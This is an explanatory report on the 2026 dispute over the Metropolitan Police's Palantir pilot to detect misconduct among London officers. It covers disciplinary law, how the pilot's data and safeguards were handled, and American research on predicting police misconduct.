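# The Metropolitan Police Federation's objection to Palantir AI monitoring of London officers

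## The London police, their staff association and how officers are disciplined

In April 2026 the Metropolitan Police Service, London's police force, announced that it had used software from the American company Palantir to look for misconduct among its own officers, and that hundreds of them now faced some form of action. The Metropolitan Police Federation, the staff association for more than 30,000 rank-and-file officers in London, objected within days. It called the monitoring an invasion of privacy and complained that the force had never told it Palantir's AI would be used. Much of the dispute depends on the unusual legal position of British police officers, who cannot join a trade union and have their own disciplinary system.

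The Metropolitan Police, or the Met, is the largest police force in the United Kingdom. It polices more than nine million Londoners across 620 square miles and coordinates counter-terrorism policing for the whole country, according to its *Un-audited Statement of Accounts 2025/26*. The *Quarterly Finance and Performance Report Quarter 3 2025/26* from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) lists 31,613 police officers and 11,518 police staff at the end of December 2025. It also lists 1,418 community support officers, who wear uniform but cannot arrest anyone, and 1,053 volunteer special constables. Officer numbers fell from 34,523 in April 2023 to 31,181 in March 2026, according to the London Assembly's *Funding a decline in Met officer numbers* (2026), and the Met has budgeted for 30,451 in 2026/27.

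Sir Mark Rowley, Commissioner since September 2022, runs the force and directs its officers and staff. MOPAC, acting on behalf of the Mayor of London, controls the money, owns the assets, enters into contracts and holds the Commissioner to account. It can therefore block the Met's choice of supplier, as it did when it declined to award a large technology contract in May 2026. The Mayor also chairs the London Policing Board, which has tracked the Met's reform plan since 2023. Outside City Hall, a national inspectorate examines the force's performance, and the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) investigates or oversees the most serious allegations against officers.

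### The Federation and what it can demand

Police officers in England and Wales hold the public office of constable, whose powers belong to each officer personally. They serve under regulations made by the Home Secretary rather than a contract of employment. A sacked officer therefore cannot bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, but can still bring a discrimination claim.

Parliament responded to the police strikes of 1918 and 1919 with the Police Act 1919, which banned officers from joining trade unions and created the Police Federation as a substitute. The Police Act 1996 keeps that arrangement. With narrow exceptions, officers may not belong to a union, and anyone who induces an officer to withhold service commits a crime. Police staff, who unlike officers have employment contracts, can join unions.

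The Federation represents constables, sergeants, inspectors and chief inspectors. Superintendents and chief superintendents have a separate association, so the Federation does not speak for all Met officers. It is the London branch of the Police Federation of England and Wales (the national Federation), which argues with the Home Office about pay, pensions and regulations for officers in all 43 territorial forces. The London branch deals with the Met, advises members in trouble, finds them representatives and lawyers, and makes its own public statements.

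The Federation has a right to be consulted on some matters but not others. Before changing the conduct regulations, the Home Secretary must show a draft to an advisory board on which the national Federation sits. The Federation has much weaker rights within a single force. The 1996 Act allows it to represent officers in matters of "welfare and efficiency" and to speak for them in disciplinary proceedings, but these rights do not entitle it to hear about a decision before the force makes it. The law that requires employers to give recognised trade unions certain information for collective bargaining does not cover police officers. Health and safety is an exception, since the Federation can appoint safety representatives and a force must consult them about the health and safety effects of new technology.

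The Federation had no general right to a say over which software the Met bought. If the force kept quiet about Palantir, it may have treated its officers poorly, but that would not by itself have breached trade union law. Data protection law imposes separate duties. The Federation can complain in public, pay for litigation and speak to other bodies. In November 2026, for instance, the London Assembly's Police and Crime Committee arranged a question session with it. The Assembly's *How are officers handling significant changes within the Met?* advertised the session as a chance to hear how officers were coping.

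### How a disciplinary case runs

The Police (Conduct) Regulations 2020 set out the procedure for judging officers against the national Standards of Professional Behaviour, including those on honesty, use of force and confidentiality. Misconduct is a breach serious enough to justify disciplinary action, meaning a written warning or worse. Gross misconduct is a breach serious enough to justify dismissal. Line managers deal with lesser failings through "reflective practice", which is meant to help officers learn and is not a disciplinary outcome.

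A case begins with an allegation from a member of the public, a colleague or the force's own searches. Professional Standards, the part of the Met that investigates its officers and staff, then makes a severity assessment, deciding whether the allegation, if true, would amount to misconduct, gross misconduct or neither. This assessment does not determine whether the alleged conduct happened, so an officer whom the force is "assessing for misconduct" may have done nothing wrong.

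If the force investigates, it must give the officer a written notice of investigation, though it can delay the notice where an early warning might damage the inquiry. The notice describes the alleged conduct and how serious the force thinks it is. It also explains the officer's right to advice from the Federation and to a "police friend", usually a colleague or Federation representative, who can attend interviews and speak on the officer's behalf. The force can suspend the officer in the meantime, on full pay and not as a punishment. It must first consider moving the officer to other duties and conclude that this will not work, and it must also decide that the investigation or the public interest requires suspension.

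When the investigator has reported, the force decides whether there is a case to answer. Misconduct normally goes to an internal misconduct meeting, which cannot end in dismissal. Gross misconduct goes to a misconduct hearing, normally held in public, where a panel decides whether the allegation is more likely than not to be true. For example, at a four-day hearing in June 2026, described in the Metropolitan Police's *Former DC Lindsay Blackman chair's finding and outcome*, a representative presented the force's case and a legally qualified adviser assisted the panel. The former officer did not attend and had no lawyer, but a Federation representative followed the hearing by video link. The panel described its purpose as maintaining public confidence, upholding standards and protecting the public.

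The force can skip much of this process and hold an accelerated hearing when the evidence is indisputable and acting quickly is in the public interest.

A panel can impose a written warning, which lasts 18 months, or a final written warning, which lasts two to five years. It can also demote or dismiss an officer, and dismissed officers go on a national list of people barred from policing. Officers accused of gross misconduct are not always dismissed. Pump Court's *Defence Team Secures Final Written Warnings in High-Profile Met Police Gross Misconduct* (2025) describes a case in which three Met officers faced that allegation over the strip-search of a child and kept their jobs. Under stricter rules made in 2025 for newer cases, dismissal is presumed once a panel finds gross misconduct, unless the circumstances are exceptional. An officer can appeal to a Police Appeals Tribunal.

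The disciplinary process is slow. MOPAC reported that the Met took an average of 371 days to finish a conduct matter in the last quarter of 2025, 31 days fewer than a year before. Line managers and supervisors were 1.5 times as likely to refer officers from ethnic minorities into the misconduct system as white officers, a gap the Met has promised to reduce.

Prevention notices are not part of this procedure. The Met sent around 530 of them in April 2026: about 500 to officers it suspected of abusing the shift-rostering system, and 30 to officers it suspected, without corroboration, of hiding membership of the Freemasons. The 2020 regulations do not provide for such notices, so a prevention notice is neither a disciplinary written warning nor a finding against the officer. When the Met announced the notices, it cited no legal basis for them and did not explain how long a notice stays on an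 officer's file or whether the officer can contest it. An officer facing a misconduct charge gets a notice of investigation, a police friend and a chance to contest the allegation. It is unclear whether an officer who receives a prevention notice gets any of these.

### Why the Met was looking for bad officers

In March 2021 Wayne Couzens, a serving Met officer, used his police warrant card to falsely arrest Sarah Everard as she walked home through south London, then raped and murdered her. After the murder, the Met commissioned Baroness Louise Casey to review its culture. She reported in March 2023 that the force was institutionally racist, misogynist and homophobic and had failed to protect the public from officers who abuse women. A further review, by Fairfield, found all three prejudices still present in November 2026, according to London City Hall's *Benali Hamdache AM calls for the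 Metropolitan Police to be broken up*, a statement from a Green member of the London Assembly.

The Met first responded by trying to remove people faster, partly through vetting, the background check that every officer must pass. Under a scheme called Operation Assure, it reviewed officers with worrying histories, withdrew their clearance and then dismissed them for not having it. Sergeant Lino Di Maria, who denied allegations that included rape and domestic abuse, challenged this with the Federation's backing, and the High Court ruled in his favour in February 2025. According to *On 11 February 2025, the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police*, by the law firm Saunders, he argued that he had lost his clearance over unproven allegations without any proper chance to test them. Mrs Justice Lang held that the statutory misconduct procedures were the "intended and proper legal route" for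 deciding such allegations, a passage the Metropolitan Police Federation quoted with approval. The Federation added that it did not want to keep unfit officers in the job, but that they were entitled to a fair process. It made much the same argument about Palantir a year later.

The government responded with the Police (Vetting) Regulations 2025, in force since May 2025, under which an officer who cannot hold vetting clearance automatically loses their job. The Met dismissed its first officer under them at the end of March 2026 and was considering another 84 cases. It also won an appeal on the underlying point of law. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins legal challenge as part of determined drive for higher standards* described the result as allowing forces to weigh all misconduct allegations in vetting, whereas the High Court had ruled out most unproven ones. This probably makes an unproven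 suspicion more dangerous to an officer's career than before. In April, the Met did not address whether a prevention notice could count against an officer at their next vetting.

In October 2025 the BBC's investigative programme *Panorama* broadcast undercover footage from Charing Cross police station of officers making racist, misogynistic and anti-Muslim remarks and bragging about using force. The Met had already suspended nine officers and one member of staff within 48 hours of receiving the allegations, and accelerated proceedings later led to the dismissal of ten serving or former officers, as the Metropolitan Police's *Annual Governance Statement 2025/26* records. In the Metropolitan Police's *Statement in relation to this evening's BBC Panorama*, Rowley promised to use AI "to spot early signs and troubling trends" in staff behaviour. The pilot with Palantir followed from that promise.

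In January 2026 the Met published Operation Jorica, a review of its vetting and hiring over the ten years to April 2023, during which a national recruitment drive had pushed forces to hire quickly. About 5,100 recruits had gone through only limited checks, and the force estimated that some 1,200 people who joined might otherwise have failed vetting. A panel set up partly to reduce racial disparities had also overturned refusals for 114 people who went on to join, some of whom later committed misconduct or crimes. The Met's announcement, *Met continues drive to raise standards following historical vetting review*, mentioned that the force was "working with the private sector" on a pilot to improve its intelligence about staff, but did not name the company.

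By then the Met was already monitoring its workforce fairly closely. It checked everyone against crime and intelligence databases every day and had assigned 200 more officers to find wrongdoing. More than 1,500 officers and staff had left over three years for falling short of its standards. Internal reports of wrongdoing had risen from around 400 in 2021/22 to 1,400 in 2024/25. From December 2025 the Met required everyone to declare past or present membership of organisations such as the Freemasons. These methods mostly depended on a colleague reporting wrongdoing, an officer making a declaration or a name appearing in a crime database. Patterns in ordinary personnel records, such as shifts and absences, were harder to see because the records were kept in separate systems.

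### Palantir

Palantir sells software that joins up data from separate databases so that an organisation can search and analyse it in one place. Peter Thiel, the American billionaire and early backer of Donald Trump, founded it with several others in 2003. According to Help Net Security's *Met Police face criticism for using AI to spy on their own* (2026), Palantir's products began in military intelligence for the United States and its allies. Companies and public bodies now use them too. In Britain its customers include the Ministry of Defence and NHS England, which in 2023 awarded a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million for a national data platform. Objections to the company are mostly about its other clients. It supplies the US immigration agency ICE with software for finding and tracking people to deport, and in January 2024 it agreed to support the Israeli military's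 war effort. The Justice Gap, a British magazine about law, lists Palantir's work with the Trump administration, the Israeli military and the NHS as the main sources of controversy. Palantir usually replies that its customers own and control their data and that it only provides the tools.

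## October 2025 to March 2026: how the Palantir pilot was set up

The fullest account of the pilot's design is the Met's data protection impact assessment, a document that organisations must complete before processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The Met completed a first version on 3 November 2025 and kept editing it. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* analyses a 34-page copy that the magazine received in June 2026, whose last dated entry is from 31 March. The Met called the assessment "an evolving document", so it may have closed some of the gaps since.

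### What the Met wanted

The Met said the pilot was meant to respond to "the gravity of recent events" and to the *Panorama* documentary. The project, formally called the Culture Standards and Integrity Ecosystem, was part of the force's reform plan, A New Met for London.

The plan was to apply a "public health approach" to complaints, corruption and misconduct, with three tiers of prevention. In medicine, primary prevention stops a disease from starting (vaccination), secondary prevention catches it early (screening), and tertiary prevention limits the damage once someone is ill. In a police force, the first tier might mean reducing overtime in a team whose members all work too much of it. The second might be a conversation with an officer whose absences are increasing, and the third an investigation of someone already suspected of corruption.

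The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because a doctor who screens a patient cannot sack them. The Met can respond to a run of sick days by offering help or opening a misconduct investigation. It acknowledged both uses in April 2026, writing that earlier warnings would let officers get support or "face appropriate action before problems escalate".

To do this, the Met wanted an "enterprise data observatory" holding about 90 metrics drawn from 90 data sources. A data source is a set of records, such as the shift roster, and a metric is a number calculated from those records, such as the share of an officer's shifts lost to sickness. The London Assembly's police committee heard about the observatory in March 2026 during a discussion of racial disparities in misconduct cases, according to an AI-generated summary of the meeting, Open Council Network's *Police and Crime Committee* (2026).

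The assessment covers more than 50,000 current employees and some former ones. MOPAC's workforce figures for the end of December 2025 total only about 45,600, even including volunteers and community support officers. The Met may have counted contractors, or MOPAC may have counted part-time staff as fractions of a post. By either count, the pilot covered nearly the whole workforce, including thousands of civilian staff whom the Federation does not represent.

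### How a platform like Foundry works

The Met has given few details of how it set up Foundry, the Palantir product it bought, but an example with an invented officer makes it easy to follow how the platform usually works.

Constable Daniel Reed appears in three of the Met's systems. The roster lists him by his shoulder number, the sickness records by his payroll number, and the register of officers' second jobs by his name and date of birth.

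First, software connections copy each system's contents into Foundry on a schedule, leaving the originals in place. Bedfordshire Police, which also uses Foundry, described this step in its own assessment. Colbert and Chowdhury (2026), in *Palantir*, reported for the campaign group Good Law Project that the force planned to use records from Athena, a data-sharing system covering nine forces, to "populate content in applications developed on the Foundry platform".

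Next, the software has to match the three entries to one man. Engineers write rules for this, for example a table that pairs shoulder numbers with payroll numbers. Foundry can then link Reed's shifts, absences and second job in a single record. This is the first step that can get an innocent officer into trouble. If the Met employs two Daniel Reeds and a clerk has mistyped a date of birth, a loose matching rule could attach one man's weekend job to the other man's sick leave.

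An analyst then defines the measures. Suppose the roster gave Reed 110 shifts over six months and the sickness records show that he missed 33, an absence rate of 30%. The analyst might write a rule that flags anyone who has missed more than 20% of their shifts and has a declared second job. Reed meets both conditions, but the same behaviour would not be flagged if the threshold were 35%.

The results appear on dashboards of charts and lists. A senior manager might see only that Reed's team has twice the average sickness rate, while Professional Standards sees Reed's name. Because he meets the rule, an investigator also receives a flag, which is a record or pattern for a person to examine.

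The joined records have several possible explanations. Reed may be drawing sick pay while working weekends at a gym, which could end his career. Or he may have had a knee operation and given up the gym job months ago, without anyone updating the register. The investigator cannot tell which is true from the three sets of records, and so has to ask Reed, his supervisor or the gym. The Met published a very similar example, of an officer who rarely attends the workplace and has declared a second job. It said Professional Standards would then check whether the officer was following policy and whether further action or support was needed.

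Foundry mainly makes records easier to search. Previously an investigator needed some reason to look Reed up in three systems. Once the Met has joined the records, it can run one rule across 50,000 people, almost none of whom are suspected of anything. Matt Jukes, the Met's deputy commissioner, told the London Assembly in May 2026 that officers were under no "additional surveillance in the workplace", a remark repeated in Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe*. That description is reasonable if surveillance means collecting new information, but much less convincing if it includes drawing new conclusions about people from information they handed over for other reasons.

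### Which records went in

The Met does not appear to have published a list of the 90 sources. An MP asked the Home Office in June 2026 which categories of data Palantir had received. The minister, Sarah Jones, replied that her department does not review police forces' impact assessments and did not hold the information, as Parallel Parliament's *Metropolitan Police* (2026) records. The Met's statements and the assessment do identify some of the data:

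- Sickness, absence and overtime, which the Met named in a statement quoted in Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct*.
- Records from Centurion, a widely used police system for public complaints, conduct allegations, internal grievances and civil claims.
- Information relating to disabled employees, stop and search encounters, and custody.
- Workplace attendance and declared second jobs, going by the Met's published example.

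Centurion is probably the most sensitive of these for an officer's career, since it holds unproven allegations as well as proven ones. It also holds information about complainants. The Met stated on the assessment form that the project would involve data on children under 13 and other vulnerable people. These people probably appear in complaints and custody records, in which case the pilot processed some information about the public as well as the workforce.

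Colbert and Chowdhury, who also saw the assessment, list further categories that the Met said it would process: ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life, sexual orientation and criminal convictions. The Met would have to declare such data even if a grievance only mentioned somebody's religion or relationship in passing, so the list does not show that it loaded a table of its officers' sexual orientations. But software that reads the text of grievances can read these mentions too. The Met acknowledged in the assessment that it was sharing additional data to support broader insights, and its data protection officer questioned whether all of it was necessary.

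Officers worried most about location tracking. Matt Cane, the Federation's general secretary, complained of "continuous 24/7 geolocation tracking", according to Colbert and Osborne-Crowley (2026), in *New fears over spread of Palantir’s influence after ‘Big Brother’ Met police*. An officer told them that the Met could use work phones and laptops to see "where we are, where we've been". Neither quotation comes with evidence that location data from those devices went into Foundry. The Met did state in the assessment that the project would involve "tracking, monitoring or surveillance" of people in places open to the public. That wording would cover phone tracking, but it is a broad category on a standard form and does not identify a data source.

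The closest thing to evidence is a letter from Jukes (2026) to the Deputy Mayor for Policing, *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*. He wrote that a check on a work phone had used AI analysis "combined with EBACS data". He did not spell out the acronym, which probably refers to the electronic system controlling access to Met buildings. Such a system records which pass opened which door and when. This coarse location data is good enough to test whether someone came to the office, but it cannot show where an officer goes at the weekend.

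There is fair evidence that investigators combined building access records with the new analysis, but none of these sources shows GPS or other device tracking data entering Foundry. The Met's assurance that it used only data it "already lawfully holds" does not rule out device tracking, because the Met manages tens of thousands of phones and may well already hold data on where they have been.

### How much of it was AI

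Copying, matching and counting are ordinary database work, and the rule that picked out Daniel Reed needed no AI. The official contract notice, reproduced in UK Spending's *Unified Data Platform Phase 1* (2026), describes a modest role for AI. The Met was buying a trial of Foundry on "structured and unstructured datasets" (tables and material such as free text). The trial's three objectives were to make data from standalone systems usable for professional standards work without delay, to produce management reports from back-office data, and to test whether the tool could find patterns, automate some analysis and support "officer-led decisions".

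In the assessment, the Met answered yes to the use of AI, automated decision-making and the profiling of individuals. It has also said publicly that automation supports professional judgement and does not replace it. Both can be true if software chooses whom to flag and people make every decision after that, though being flagged can still matter a good deal to an officer.

Jukes described only one specific use of AI, the phone case. It began with a lawful business monitoring check, which uses the Met's existing software for watching its own devices. AI analysis of the phone, together with the EBACS data, then confirmed that inappropriate images involved a colleague. Jukes did not name the AI model or explain how it analysed the phone, such as by comparing faces or reading messages. Investigators also used lawful business monitoring alongside Foundry in the case of James Deller, the head of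 the Met's volunteer constables, and Hits Radio's report does not separate what each tool contributed. Some results that the Met credits to Palantir may therefore have depended heavily on software the Met already had.

Jukes's other claims are harder to assess. He described an "always on 'discovery' tool" that identifies wrongdoing around the clock, and wrote that the pilot had uncovered 7,000 anomalies which "may indicate error or manipulation". An anomaly could be as simple as two overlapping shifts, which an ordinary database query would find. He did not say how many turned out to be clerical errors, so the total is weak evidence of misconduct. He was also defending a much larger Palantir purchase at the time, which is a reason to give somewhat less weight to his description of the pilot as "game changing".

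There is little evidence on the technology's accuracy. Colbert and Chowdhury found that, according to the assessment, the Met was still developing its criteria for judging accuracy, relevance and the reduction of bias, and had not completed an ethical review. According to another AI-generated summary, Open Council Network's *Police and Crime Committee* (2026), Jukes later told the Assembly on 17 June that the Met had tested the technology for accuracy and fairness across demographic groups. The summary includes no results, and the Met may have done this testing after March.

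At the March meeting, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, the Deputy Mayor for Policing, stressed the need for a "human feedback loop". This would mean investigators record how each flag turned out and analysts adjust the rules accordingly. For example, if nine in ten officers flagged under the sickness rule had an innocent explanation, an analyst could raise the threshold or drop the rule.

### Why the Met did not use its own platform

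The Met already had an in-house project to bring its data together, the Enterprise Data Platform. According to Jukes, the force had "tried and failed on several occasions" to join up its workforce records, and the platform was progressing too slowly and could deliver only part of what the Met wanted. He wrote that Bedfordshire Police, City of London Police and NHS England all strongly recommended Palantir. Bedfordshire and NHS England were already Palantir customers, so they had relevant experience, but perhaps also some interest in defending their own choice.

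The Met gave similar reasons in the assessment. It said engineers were still connecting systems to the in-house platform, which lacked Foundry's AI functions, while Palantir was faster and could produce a first working version in the time available. The Met also wrote that Foundry had "more enhanced capability" and that the pilot was "validating that", so it was relying partly on the trial to establish that Foundry was better. It described alternatives as "considered but not viable", but Computer Weekly found no other supplier named in the document and no criteria for comparing them.

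The argument from speed was only partly right. Palantir's first working version slipped from January to April, according to dated notes in the assessment, but this was still probably quicker than waiting for the in-house platform. Jukes estimated in June that the Met's own data infrastructure would need several years before it might match some features of the larger system he wanted to buy from Palantir.

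The Met recognised that this choice carried a "risk of lock-in with multiple data sources routing outside of" the in-house platform, which it had intended to be the central point for its data flows. If the Met wants to leave Foundry, it must reconnect elsewhere every system it has connected directly to Foundry.

Palantir states in a listing on the government's Digital Marketplace that it can export all the data in its platform in raw formats. This is of limited help because the Met still has the original records. The matching rules, the 90 metrics, the dashboards and the habits of the investigators who use them would probably be the hardest parts to replace.

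### A three-month pilot that lasted more than six

The Met planned for the pilot to take 8 to 12 weeks. Dated entries that Computer Weekly extracted from the assessment show how far the pilot overran. They repeatedly mention a "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a system that users can try.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | The contract with Palantir begins, with an end date of 13 January |
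| 3 November | The Met completes the assessment; Foundry has a connection to its first Met system, the in-house data platform |
| 18 December | Live Met data starts going into Foundry |
| 8 January 2026 | The Met extends the pilot to 31 March |
| 9 January | The Met notes that Palantir is not yet able to start a pilot, and expects user testing to begin once a first version is ready on 30 January |
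| 13 January | The original contract end date arrives, when the data was due for deletion |
| 22 January | The Met now expects the first version on 1 April |
| 4 March | The Met extends the pilot to the end of April |
| 12 March | There is still no version to test, because Palantir is taking in more data and the dashboards are unfinished |
| 31 March | The Met extends the contract to 30 April, and its data protection officer submits advice |

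Jukes attributed the first extension to "the potential we saw during the first three months". For about nine of those thirteen weeks, Foundry held no live data. The Met agreed the extension three weeks after Foundry began receiving live data, and a day before noting that Palantir could not yet start the pilot. The potential may have been in how quickly Palantir's engineers could connect old systems, which the Met had previously failed to do, since it is unlikely to have come from investigators using the finished tool.

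On 16 March, four days after the note that there was nothing to test, a senior officer from the Professionalism Directorate briefed the Deputy Mayor on the pilot and the Met's ambition to use the same approach elsewhere in the force. If the first version arrived on 1 April, investigators had at most a few weeks to get used to it before the Met announced hundreds of cases that month.

Stotles' *Unified Data Platform Phase 1* lists the contract's value as £489,999, just under the £500,000 threshold above which the Met needed MOPAC's approval. Colbert and Osborne-Crowley give its original term as 1 February to 30 April 2026. If those dates are right, live data had been going into Foundry for more than six weeks before the contract began.

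The most likely explanation is that there were two periods of about three months each, and that the published contract covers only the second. Jukes described a three-month pilot followed by a three-month extension, which the Met bought through G-Cloud 14, a government catalogue of pre-approved cloud suppliers. According to the AI-generated summary of the June committee meeting, he put the cost at just under £490,000 for "an extended three-month period", which is consistent with this.

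However, this leaves the second half of January uncovered and does not explain why the Met called the second period "Phase 1" or what it paid for the first. Jukes cited the published notice as the record of the pilot without distinguishing the two periods, so £489,999 may have been the price of both. It is unclear from the sources which is right.

### Controls the Met had not finished

Several protections were incomplete during this period. The assessment lists automated access controls, which decide who may open which records, as "partially implemented", and access logging as "planned but not yet in place". Without a log of who looked at what, the Met would struggle to prove that, say, a sergeant had opened a colleague's sickness record out of curiosity. The risk was familiar, because the Met disciplines officers for misusing police databases in this way.

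The Met had also not established whether the system could manage the review, retention and disposal of data, even though the original plan involved deleting the data in January. It had not planned any performance tests, and it had no documentation of how data moved and changed through the system. Such documentation could matter a great deal to someone in Daniel Reed's position. If he contested a flag, the Met would need to trace his 30% absence rate back to the original roster and sickness entries to check whether the software had matched them correctly.

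The Met did not fully test the system on a separate test version before using real records, as an organisation normally would. The project's senior responsible officer, the person accountable for it, wrote on 3 November that testing "in situ", on the system itself, had partly reduced the risk. The officer called the decision "a balance between maintaining the speed of the pilot and ensuring appropriate safeguards" and was satisfied with the testing so far.

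What *Panorama* had just broadcast about Charing Cross was a reason to accept some risk and move quickly. But the officer signed off the testing more than six weeks before live data entered Foundry, when the harder work of matching and interpreting real records had barely begun. Each later extension gave the Met time to finish the controls, but on 31 March its data protection officer was still recommending a clear policy on handling the data, training for the staff who used Foundry, and audits to make their use of it fully traceable.

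## February 2026: the pilot becomes public, and the claim that sickness and overtime point to misconduct

Until February 2026 the Met declined to confirm whether it used Palantir's software. The Guardian then reported that the force was using the company's AI on its own workforce, and the Met acknowledged a "time-limited pilot", according to HR Grapevine's *'Automated suspicion'* (2026). By then Foundry had held live data about officers and staff for roughly two months.

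The Met told Police Professional that it was combining records from separate systems because there was "evidence to suggest a correlation" between high levels of sickness, absence or overtime and "failings in standards, culture and behaviour". It did not mention the complaints files or the information about disabled employees that its impact assessment also covered.

Police Professional described the software in more detail than the Met, writing that it gives each officer a risk score and reports anyone above a set threshold to Professional Standards. It said the data included changes in an officer's finances, access to unrelated files and large numbers of public complaints, whether or not they were upheld. The magazine gave no source for this description, and the Met did not mention scores or a threshold in its statement. A rule like the one that picked out the invented Constable Reed can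 work without an overall score, so it is unclear whether the Met ever gave its officers one.

The national Federation called the approach "automated suspicion" and warned that "opaque or untested tools" could mistake an unsustainable workload, sickness or overtime for wrongdoing. It said forces should concentrate on proper supervision, fair processes and human judgment. The Met did not yet have a version of the system to test, so "untested" was accurate.

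### Is there evidence for the correlation?

The Met does not appear to have published evidence that sickness and overtime point to misconduct. In its April announcement it wrote "Evidence shows" that persistent absence, unusual overtime and repeated misuse of systems can point to deeper issues with "wellbeing, behaviour or integrity", but it cited no study and gave no figures. This claim is also weaker than the one it made in February. Persistent sickness can indicate poor wellbeing, so the April claim would be true even if sick officers were no more likely than their colleagues to break the rules.

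The evidence probably did not come from the unfinished pilot. Perhaps the Met reviewed the files of officers it had dismissed and noticed that many had been absent a lot. That would be a reasonable place to start, but the Met would also need to know how many honest officers had been absent just as much.

The Met had been more careful in July 2024, when it answered a freedom of information request about disciplinary investigations and mental health absences. It released the figures but added that it was "not suggesting there is any correlation between sickness and disciplinary matters". This cautioned against reading too much into the figures and does not show that there is no correlation. Still, the Met has not explained what it learned in the following 19 months.

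Even a real correlation could have several causes. Officers under investigation may go off sick because of the stress, in which case the sickness follows the allegation and can't help predict it. Officers who work a lot of overtime may deal with more members of the public and so attract more complaints. Trauma could cause both absences and outbursts. If Professional Standards looks harder at people with poor attendance, it will find more wrongdoing among them even if they behave no worse than anyone else.

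A good test would be to take everyone's records up to a certain date, predict who will get into trouble, and then check who did. Researchers have done this with data from two American police departments.

### Charlotte and Chicago

Many American police departments have an "early intervention system", which flags officers who seem likely to get into trouble so that a supervisor can offer training or counselling. Most of these systems have used simple thresholds, such as three uses of force within 90 days.

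*Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (2016) describes a replacement system that Carton, Helsby and colleagues built for the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department in North Carolina, which had about 1,800 officers. They calculated 432 facts about each officer from records of complaints, arrests, dispatches, training, second jobs and much else. They fed these into a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on earlier years to predict which officers would have an "adverse event" in the next one. Adverse events included upheld complaints and unjustified uses of force, but also preventable accidents and injuries, so the category was broader than misconduct.

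Of the 1,509 officers in the comparison, 83 went on to have an adverse event. The model flagged 475 officers, including 48 of those 83. The other 427 had no adverse event in the period. The old thresholds did worse, with 43 correct flags and 624 wrong ones. The new model was a clear improvement, but only about 10% of the officers it flagged had an adverse event, compared with about 5.5% of all officers in the comparison.

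A department can get a better hit rate by flagging fewer officers. *Aequitas* (2018), a paper about a toolkit for auditing algorithms for bias, reports that 28 of the 100 officers a similar police model ranked as riskiest had an adverse event within the year. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), a survey of research, lists Charlotte-Mecklenburg, Nashville and San Francisco among the places that had adopted such systems or were doing so.

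The best predictors in Charlotte came from an officer's internal affairs history. Officers whom the department had repeatedly found at fault were likely to be at fault again. Sick leave played a smaller and less clear part. The old system flagged heavy use of it, and Carton and colleagues included those alerts in the model's data. But they left misuse of sick leave out of the events they tried to predict, because they considered it less serious. Their results therefore give little direct support to the Met's claim about sickness.

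The claim about overtime has slightly more support. In a separate, exploratory analysis, Carton and colleagues compared 929 dispatches that ended in an adverse event with 8,361 that did not. The number of hours an officer had already been on duty was one of several factors that raised the predicted risk, although details of the call mattered much more. This suggests that tired officers make more mistakes or lose patience more easily, which is a reason to end their shifts on time but gives no grounds for suspecting them of fraud.

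*Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) used far more data, drawn from the records of every sworn officer in the Chicago Police Department from 2010 to 2018. The records covered 12,000 to 13,000 officers each year and gave 113,768 yearly observations in total. For each officer and year, the researchers predicted misconduct over the following two years, using a model trained without that officer's records. On-duty misconduct meant an upheld complaint about conduct such as excessive force or a wrongful arrest. Off-duty misconduct meant any complaint, upheld or not, about matters such as domestic incidents, drink, drugs and fights.

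The table shows how often the flags in the two cities were right. The Chicago figures are yearly averages for the 5% of officers the models ranked riskiest.

| System | Officers flagged | Had the predicted event | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte, old thresholds | 667 | 43 (6%) | 624 (94%) |
| Charlotte, new model | 475 | 48 (10%) | 427 (90%) |
| Chicago, on-duty misconduct | 632 | 53 (8%) | 579 (92%) |
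| Chicago, off-duty misconduct | 632 | 116 (18%) | 516 (82%) |

These Chicago numbers slightly understate the models' accuracy, because they count a flag as wrong when an officer flagged for one kind of misconduct went on to commit the other kind. Using a broader definition of misconduct, Stoddard and colleagues found that 30% to 40% of flagged officers committed it, which still means that most did not. The on-duty model flagged 5% of officers, but this group included only 22% of those with on-duty misconduct.

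Past complaints were again the most useful information, and their number mattered more than their seriousness. Complaints that investigators had not upheld also helped a lot. A model given only upheld complaints identified about half as many officers as one given all complaints. *Good Cop, Bad Cop* (2019), an earlier study of Chicago, similarly found that civilian allegations predict later civil rights lawsuits, especially for the worst 1% of officers. These findings are awkward for anyone who wants forces to ignore unproven allegations, including the national Federation to the extent that it objects to profiling officers at all. They also give the Met a decent argument for analysing the complaints in Centurion.

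The argument for analysing sickness is much weaker. The Chicago models had five years of attendance records. But a model that used only complaints identified 16% of the officers with on-duty misconduct, compared with 22% for the full model. Attendance, uses of force, arrests, assignments and experience together added only about six percentage points, and attendance can account for only part of that. For off-duty misconduct, they added less than three points. Attendance may carry some of the same information as complaints, but a force that already has the complaints would probably learn little more from it.

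The results may not carry over to London. American officers use force more often, and neither study was designed to find roster fraud or officers abusing their authority for sex. The methods are also old, and Charlotte removed all written narratives before handing over its data. A current language model could read the full text of every complaint and might well predict better. The Met would have to test this on its own records, and it has published no such test.

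### Whether intervention works

Finding risky officers is only useful if a department can then do something that helps. Carton and colleagues described the evidence on early intervention systems as mixed. Some departments received fewer complaints after adopting one, but this might be because officers behaved better or because they avoided confrontations by doing less police work.

Better evidence supports particular kinds of training. Stoddard and colleagues describe two randomised trials. In one, supervisors discussed with an officer the decisions he or she had made in a recent incident. Use of force fell by as much as half over the next six weeks, but complaints did not measurably change and officers made about a sixth fewer arrests. In the other, officers learned to question their first impression of a situation before acting, and use of force fell by 22%.

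Both trials tested a form of help, so they don't show whether a prevention notice or a misconduct investigation changes how officers behave, or whether any particular intervention would benefit officers flagged for absence.

### Rule checks and predictions

The American models estimate who might do something wrong in future. Much of what the Met wanted from Foundry is simpler and easier to defend.

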